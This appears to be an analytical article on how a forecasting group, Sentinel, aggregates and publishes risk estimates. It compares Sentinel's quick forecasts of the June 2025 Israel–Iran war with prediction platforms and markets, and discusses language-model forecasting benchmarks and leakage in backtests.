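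It is a worse description of six people estimating the danger from AI over ten years. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within the decade, a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it came, and a 20% chance if it did not. These give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, the highest forecast of the six. Someone who forecasts 1% presumably rejects one of those assumptions altogether. If one of the six has a roughly correct view and nobody knows which, the ordinary average is the correct way to combine the forecasts, so 17.3% is probably a better summary of the AI forecasts than 9.7%.

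### When a model replaced the forecasters

Samotsvety used the best available model where one existed and combined individual forecasts where a risk called for more subjective judgement. It did not combine individual forecasts for volcanoes, solar storms, asteroids or exotic physics accidents. Any ranges given for these four categories are meant as 90% confidence intervals, whereas the ranges in the other categories run from the lowest forecast to the highest.

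For volcanoes, Sempere first guessed that between 3 and 10 eruptions in the past 2,000 years would kill a million people if they happened today, which implies a chance of 1.5% to 5% per decade. He then considered the 1815 eruption of Tambora, the most recent that might kill that many people today. A standard formula for rare events gave a 4.7% chance per decade of another eruption on that scale, and he put the chance that it would kill a million people at 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.5% to 2.4% per decade.

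The third approach used the volcanic explosivity index (VEI), a scale of eruption size. VEI 6 eruptions happen every 50 to 100 years, but very little land is densely populated, and people near a volcano can often leave in time. Sempere put the chance that one would directly kill a million people in the next decade at no more than 0.038%. VEI 7 eruptions happen every 500 to 1,000 years but can disrupt a much larger area, and he put the chance for these at 0.077% to 0.46%. The combined chance for both sizes was between 0.094% and 0.48%.

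He considered this last estimate "more grounded" than the first, but he widened the final range to 0.2% to 2% "as a judgment call". The summary table gives 1%, which is twice the top of the range from his most detailed model. The "best model" figure is therefore one person's judgement, informed by several models, with no one else's estimate to balance it. The solar storm estimate also depends on a guess. Sempere guessed that a very large storm would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of killing a million people, and the final range runs from 0.00066% to 0.71%.

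A model's estimate can also be one forecast among several. One of the five forecasts for war, 21.5%, came from data on deaths between 1400 and 2000. This seems a better way to use a model when there is little data, because the other forecasts can still move the result away from the model's estimate.

### What the weekly brief uses

A reader asked about the brief's numbers in the comments on a 2026 issue about the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Sentinel replied that the aggregate is "the geometric mean" and that the range runs from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. It did not specify whether it meant the geometric mean of odds or of probabilities. Sentinel's *Forecasting Tools*, a set of online calculators for its forecasters, offers "various aggregation methods", but Sentinel does not say there which one the brief uses.

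The brief probably uses the geometric mean of odds, but Sentinel has not confirmed this. The detailed entries from October 2024 are also labelled "geometric mean of forecaster probabilities", yet the geometric mean of the six AI probabilities is 8.7%, and only the odds formula gives the published 9.7%. The choice of method can affect the result. The lowest and highest forecasts on the Insurrection Act question were 5% and 65%, and the geometric mean of these two is 23.8% using odds and 18.0% using probabilities. Using probabilities also gives 57.7% for the event not happening, so the two results add up to only 76% instead of 100%.

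### The bird flu estimates

Around the end of 2024, Scott Alexander estimated the danger from H5N1, a bird flu virus that had spread to American cattle. In Astral Codex Ten's *H5N1*, he thanked Sempere and Sentinel for their help and quoted one of Sentinel's discussions. He counted five flu pandemics in the past century, which gives a base rate of 5% a year.

For 2025, the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 5% chance of more than 10,000 human cases in the United States, which Alexander treated as equivalent to a pandemic. Manifold, a platform where people bet mostly with play money, gave 40%. Combining the two with the geometric mean of odds would have given 15.8%. Alexander instead used the Metaculus figure alone, because Metaculus had done better in the two comparisons he knew of and its commenters seemed to know more about epidemiology. He added about 2.5 percentage points for other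 flu strains, for a total of 7.5%.

Sentinel's forecasters contributed estimates of the share of infected people who would die in such a pandemic, which ranged from 0.07% to 9%, a factor of almost 130. They explained that a pandemic strain might not descend from the mild ones in North America, and that it would have to change in unpredictable ways to spread among people. They also noted that the farm workers infected so far were probably healthier than most Americans. Alexander settled on a 7% chance that an H5N1 pandemic would be at least as severe as the 1918 flu. Multiplied by 5%, this gave about 0.35%, or 1 in 300, for the coming year.

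No H5N1 pandemic appears to have begun in 2025. If none did, Metaculus's forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025 and Manifold's has 0.16, where lower is better. But Metaculus gave a 95% chance of no pandemic that year and Manifold gave 60%, so the outcome should make a reader only about 1.6 times more inclined to trust Metaculus. Sentinel's fatality estimates remain untested because they apply only if a pandemic happens. Alexander also gave a 50% chance of an H5N1 pandemic within twenty years. A constant 5% chance each year would give 64% over that period, so he seems to have expected the annual risk to fall.

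## The Israel–Iran war of June 2025: quick forecasts beside prediction platforms

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 allows a direct comparison between Sentinel and other forecasters, because Sentinel's team, several prediction platforms and well over a thousand traders were estimating the chances of much the same events. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, the United States joined on 21 June, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

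### Three Monday issues and a podcast

Sentinel published its first numbers on 16 June, three days into the war, in its regular Monday issue, *Israel attacks Iran, US protests continue, China deploys 2 aircraft carriers* (2025), and called them "rapid-fire forecasts". The team revised most of them a week later in *US bombs Iran, India again rejects water treaty* (2025). Three of the forecasters argued about the future of the Iranian regime in a recorded discussion, Sentinel's *Iranian Regime Change*, which PodcastAI's *The Sentinel Podcast* dates to 27 June. Sentinel published new estimates on 30 June in *Iran ceasefire holding, AI regulation moratorium watered down, US executive power unhobbled* (2025).

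| Question | 16 June | 23 June | 30 June | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes Iranian soil by end of August | 43% (30% to 55%) | – | – | Yes, 21 June |
| Iran attacks a US base by end of August | 38% (25% to 48%) | 67% (55% to 75%) | – | Yes, in Qatar |
| Iran blocks the Strait of Hormuz or attacks a tanker there by end of August | 32% (25% to 45%) | 28% (15% to 42%) | – | Apparently no |
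| Iran attacks an oil facility in a Gulf state by end of August | 12% (7% to 30%) | 11% (5% to 25%) | – | Apparently no |
| US and Iran resume nuclear talks by end of August | 33% (12% to 50%) | – | – | Unclear |
| An attack that the US blames on Iran kills an American by end of August | – | 59% (40% to 70%) | – | Apparently no |
| Ayatollah Khamenei is killed or flees by end of 2025 | 58% (30% to 80%) | 65% (32% to 90%) | – | No |
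| The Islamic Republic falls by end of 2025 | 51% (20% to 78%) | 59% (23% to 90%) | 19% (10% to 70%) | No |
| Nuclear detonation in the Middle East within 12 months | 0.4% (0.05% to 1%) | 0.07% (0.01% to 0.7%) | – | Apparently no |

On 16 June the forecasters gave less than 50% to both of the attacks that followed, and more than 50% to two political upheavals that never happened. The six forecasts from that day with a known or apparent outcome, excluding the nuclear question, on which any low probability scores well, have an average Brier score of 0.24. That is barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. All six depended on the course of one war, so the poor score is closer to one error than to six separate ones.

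The forecasters' reasoning about the American strike was better than their forecast of 43%. They wrote that a limited strike would most likely use bunker-buster bombs, because Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep under a mountain. They also reported that at least 32 American refuelling aircraft had flown to Europe. Five days later, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker busters, most of them on Fordow, after refuelling from tankers that had earlier gone to Europe.

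Some of Sentinel's forecasts of 23 June fit poorly with the text around them. Its writers concluded that Iran would "likely respond meekly", noting that after the killing of General Soleimani it had given notice before striking an American base, and nobody was reported dead. Yet the forecasters put the chance of a deadly attack blamed on Iran at 59%, not far below the 67% for any Iranian strike on a base. The question about deadly attacks covered the whole world, which may partly explain the mismatch. Iran then did roughly what the writers had predicted, hitting an American airbase in Qatar after clearing the attack with the American and Qatari governments.

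After the American strikes, the team cut its estimate for a nuclear detonation to about a sixth of the earlier figure and changed the coloured circle in the title from yellow to green. Kapur explained on the podcast that the United States and Israel could keep setting the Iranian programme back if they wanted to. Sempere saw a case for a higher risk, since an unstable regime might decide that only a bomb could save it. The question was worded so loosely that a reader asked whether a test explosion would count.

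### Why the forecasters disagreed about the regime

On the podcast, Sur asked Sempere, Kapur and Lisa for the chance of regime change by two dates, let them argue for half an hour, and asked again. Lisa first gave ranges, 50–60% and 60–70%, which the group later remembered as 50% and 70%. The last row of the table shows the three forecasts combined using the geometric mean of odds.

| Forecaster | By end of August, before and after | By end of 2025, before and after |
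|---|---|---|
| Sempere | 7%, then 5% | 25%, then 20% |
| Kapur | 10%, then 11% | 15%, then 17% |
| Lisa | 50%, then 45% | 70%, then 65% |
| Combined | 17%, then 15% | 34%, then 31% |

All three accepted a low base rate. Sempere looked at Iran's neighbours over 25 years, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and got 2–4% a year. Kapur looked at Iran itself since the Second World War and counted one change imposed from outside, the 1953 coup, and one from within, the 1979 revolution, which gave 1–2% a year for each. They disagreed about how much the war should raise their estimates, and Sempere thought going from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 was too much.

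Lisa thought the evidence was strong enough. Israel had killed commanders and bombed the headquarters of Iran's internal security forces. Khamenei was 86, out of sight and perhaps ill, and it was unclear whether the plan for his succession would hold. She also cited inflation near 40%, power cuts and the closure of two-thirds of the country's mosques. Without the war, she would have expected the regime to last another one to five years.

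Kapur replied that a country of 90 million people has plenty of candidates to replace dead officials, that there had been no mass protests, and that neither Trump nor Netanyahu seemed committed to removing the regime. Sempere accepted much of Lisa's analysis but asked why it pointed to a collapse that summer when it would apply equally well to one three years later. The timing seems to have been the weakest part of her case, because inflation and empty mosques are reasons to expect a regime to fall eventually, and only the killings and Khamenei's health bore on the next few months.

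The argument changed the forecasts little. The widest gap for the end of the year shrank from 55 percentage points to 48. For August, the gap also shrank in percentage points, but the ratio of Lisa's odds to Sempere's rose from about 13 to almost 16. Sempere said he would go up slightly but then gave lower numbers, which may be a mistake in the machine-made transcript.

The opening numbers were not independent either. Sempere began by saying he was confused because Kapur and Lisa, both "great forecasters", were at opposite extremes, and he placed himself between them. Lisa said her changes came partly from her colleagues' arguments and partly from trust in their judgement, since a forecaster far from a good group has probably missed something. Such trust is sensible for an individual, but agreement that comes from it adds no new evidence.

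News changed the forecasts much more than discussion did. The team's aggregate probability that the regime would fall by the end of the year dropped from 59% on 23 June to 19% on 30 June, and the forecasters said the ceasefire made regime change less likely if it held. They now gave an 8% chance that the regime would fall by the end of August, and the highest individual estimate was 30%. Lisa had said 45% three days earlier, so either she had lowered her forecast by at least a third or she did not take part.

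The Islamic Republic was still in power at the end of 2025. Kapur's final forecast earned a Brier score of 0.03, Sempere's 0.04 and Lisa's 0.42. A much larger American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, according to Freeman Spogli Institute's *Three Perspectives on What Is Happening in Iran*. The host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast recorded on 5 March said that the Supreme Leader had been killed almost a week before. In July, Steptoe (2026) titled its analysis "Iran: A Decapitation Without a Collapse". Lisa was right that Khamenei's position was precarious, but his death did not bring down the regime, which supports Kapur's view that it could replace its leaders.

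### Five forecasts of the American strike

On 18 June, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the research institute's public forecasting site, opened a question on whether the United States would launch a kinetic strike on Iran before 1 August. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025), 90 people made 154 forecasts before the question resolved as yes on 23 June. Other groups had made numerical forecasts of almost the same event.

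| Forecasters | Date of figure | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 16 June | 31 August | 43% |
| Metaculus | 16 June | 31 July | 60% |
| Polymarket | 17 June | 30 June | 46% |
| Good Judgment Open | Final, closed 21 June | 17 July | 38% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Final, resolved 23 June | 31 July | 92% |

The Metaculus figure comes from Sentinel's issue of 16 June, which listed it a few lines below the team's 43%. The Polymarket price, set by people betting real money, comes from *Polymarket Odds on U.S. Military Action Against Iran Slide* (2025). RAND's final figure of 92% should not count as a prediction, because it may include forecasts people made after the bombs fell.

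Sentinel's 43% looks worse because its deadline, the end of August, was later than the platforms' deadlines. A strike by an earlier date would also be a strike by the end of August, so on the same wording Sentinel could not consistently give more than 43% for any earlier date. If the risk were equal every day, 43% by the end of August would imply 28% by the end of July, against 60% on Metaculus, and 10% by the end of June, against 46% on Polymarket. The risk is probably higher in the first weeks of a war, which would narrow the gaps but could not close them. If anything, the Metaculus question was also narrower, because it asked about a strike on the Iranian military.

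One strike is weak evidence about who forecasts better. A forecaster who gave 60% to an event that happened gains only 1.4 times as much support as one who gave 43%. Still, the comparison shows that a large platform had a more accurate forecast on this question, published as early as Sentinel's.

### Where the time goes

Speed depends on how long platforms take to write a question, collect forecasts and revise them, and the platforms differed at each stage. RAND took about five days to open its question. Good Judgment Open's *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2025) opened on 17 January, five months before the war. Polymarket's traders could bet on several deadlines. The contract closest to RAND's question, described in Accrue's *US military action against Iran before August*, covered American military action from 11 June to 31 July. Its start date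 suggests that it existed by about the time Israel attacked. Even Sentinel wrote on 16 June that the platforms had "moved reasonably fast to add questions".

Writing a question early does not guarantee a good warning. Metaculus' *When, in 2025, will the United States or Israel attack* (2025) opened in February for forecasts of when either country would attack an Iranian nuclear facility. At one point, when 11 people had answered, the median date was 1 November, with a 25% chance of an attack by 1 August. Israel attacked on 13 June. Only 15 people had forecast by the end.

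RAND's site collected forecasts in less than a week, and a market with money at stake can attract people faster. Struct lists 1,254 traders and $6 million in volume on a contract that covered only 19 to 21 June. The clearest advantage of a panel such as Sentinel's is that it needs only one meeting or a round of messages. Sentinel's panel produced eight connected forecasts, with reasons, on subjects from oil tankers to nuclear talks.

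A market's biggest advantage over a quick forecast is that its price is continually revised. During the night of 16 June, Polymarket's price for an American strike by the end of the month reached 66.9%. By the next morning it had fallen to 46%, after a report that Trump's envoy might meet Iran's foreign minister. Sentinel published one probability for the strike and didn't update it before the strike happened. Its forecasters may well have changed their minds during the week, but readers of the brief could not know. On 30 June, Sentinel began offering paying subscribers a chat channel where they could ask forecasters questions between issues.

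Platforms where people forecast for points rely on them to return and update their forecasts. Good Judgment Open's question drew 393 forecasts from 125 people over five months, about three each, and the crowd's forecast was still 38% when the question closed. The platform opened a new question on 23 June, about two days after the strike. Platforms are therefore slower when nobody has written the question yet or when the crowd seldom updates, but not when a busy market already has a contract open.

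### Fast prices and early warnings

A market price that moves within minutes can still be a poor early warning. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examined Polymarket before the American strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. A week earlier, 25 contracts were still open on whether a strike would come by various dates. Seven had deadlines before the strike, and all were priced below 50% and resolved as no. The other 18 resolved as yes when the strike came. The paper uses the case to show that recall, the share of events that prices flagged in advance, can be low.

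Polymarket advertises a different measure, which counts a contract as correct if its price was on the right side of 50%. In March 2025 it reported 90.4% accuracy one month before resolution. Low prices on many contracts with short deadlines can produce a high score if most of those deadlines pass without a strike, even if the price was also low on the contract that covered the strike. Sentinel's panel would also have failed this test, since its brief of 23 February gave a 38% chance of a strike by 8 March.

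Markets can draw on secret information that no panel has, because people who hold it can profit by trading on it. *Whether Is Not When* cites reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the February strike, mostly from the contract that expired that day. They placed the bets in the hours before the attack. A warning that late helps someone who can act within hours, but a team preparing a wider response would need it sooner.

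### A small panel and a large crowd

Having many forecasters protects a crowd's forecast from any one person's error, as long as they think independently. In a group of five, one confident forecaster can move the aggregate a long way, as Lisa's numbers did for regime change. But the panel and the crowds are not fully independent of each other. Kapur's work for RAND and Good Judgment may mean that his views are included in both, and Sentinel's team can read the platforms' numbers before settling on its own.

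Platforms also keep better records. RAND's site has closed, but its archive shows each question's exact wording, outcome and number of forecasters. RAND's question counted strikes on Iranian ships and troops elsewhere in the region but excluded the interception of missiles. Sentinel's one-line question did not specify whether these counted. Good Judgment Open ranks the most accurate people on each question, and Metaculus' *Will the United States and Iran sign an agreement* (2025) publishes scores for its 239 forecasters as a group. Their final forecast was a 2% chance of a nuclear agreement before September, and the question resolved as no.

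Crowd forecasts can also be nonsense. On 16 June, Sentinel copied a Metaculus figure of 51% for the chance that the two countries would announce a new nuclear deal before 1 July. The same list included a 39% chance of a signed agreement before 2029. A deal can be announced without being signed, but it is hard to believe that an announcement within two weeks was more likely than not while Tehran was under bombardment. The 51% was presumably out of date or mistyped. Sentinel printed it without comment, though it put two question marks beside Polymarket's 15% for an Iranian nuclear weapon in 2025.

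Haste also causes factual errors. A reader complained that Sentinel's 30 June issue had reported 14 more nuclear scientists killed, when 14 was the total since the war began. The issue now gives the total.

### Slow studies and automated forecasts

Sentinel contrasts its pace with that of the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock cofounded. It says the institute's publications take months or years. The institute's tournament on the risk of human extinction, for example, had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. The report came out in the summer of 2023, so the same procedure would be too slow to use during a twelve-day war.

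With its extra time and people, the institute could answer questions that Sentinel cannot. It recruited both superforecasters and subject experts, and found that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 6%. It also recorded their arguments and found that months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Sentinel's podcast had a similar result, but three people are too few to show whether discussion generally helps.

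In September 2026 the institute began making its own quick forecasts with the Automated AI Risk Outlook, in which several language models forecast catastrophic risks every week, as often as Sentinel publishes. Comparing the models' forecasts shows how much they disagree, much as Sentinel's range does for its human forecasters. However, models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

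The gap between such models and superforecasters is narrowing quickly. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of forecasting accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model, adjusted for question difficulty. By extending the trend in the models' scores, the institute estimated that they would catch up around November 2026, give or take about a year. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to who is ahead now.

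When models are tested on past events, the information they receive can reveal the outcome. ForecastBench avoids this serious problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives an example of the problem from this war. The question was whether either side would break the ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The model received a summary of search results from October, according to which the deadline had passed and exchanges of fire on 24 June would have settled the question as yes. The model could repeat this answer without forecasting anything. The answer depends on a strict reading of the rules, since Sentinel had described the ceasefire as largely holding.

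Good scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence that a model or a person can judge rare disasters well. But models are well suited to revising a forecast every day as aircraft move and politicians speak, which Sentinel did not do in the week of 16 June. If models did this reliably, the forecasters could spend more time deciding what else to ask and finding out why they disagree.
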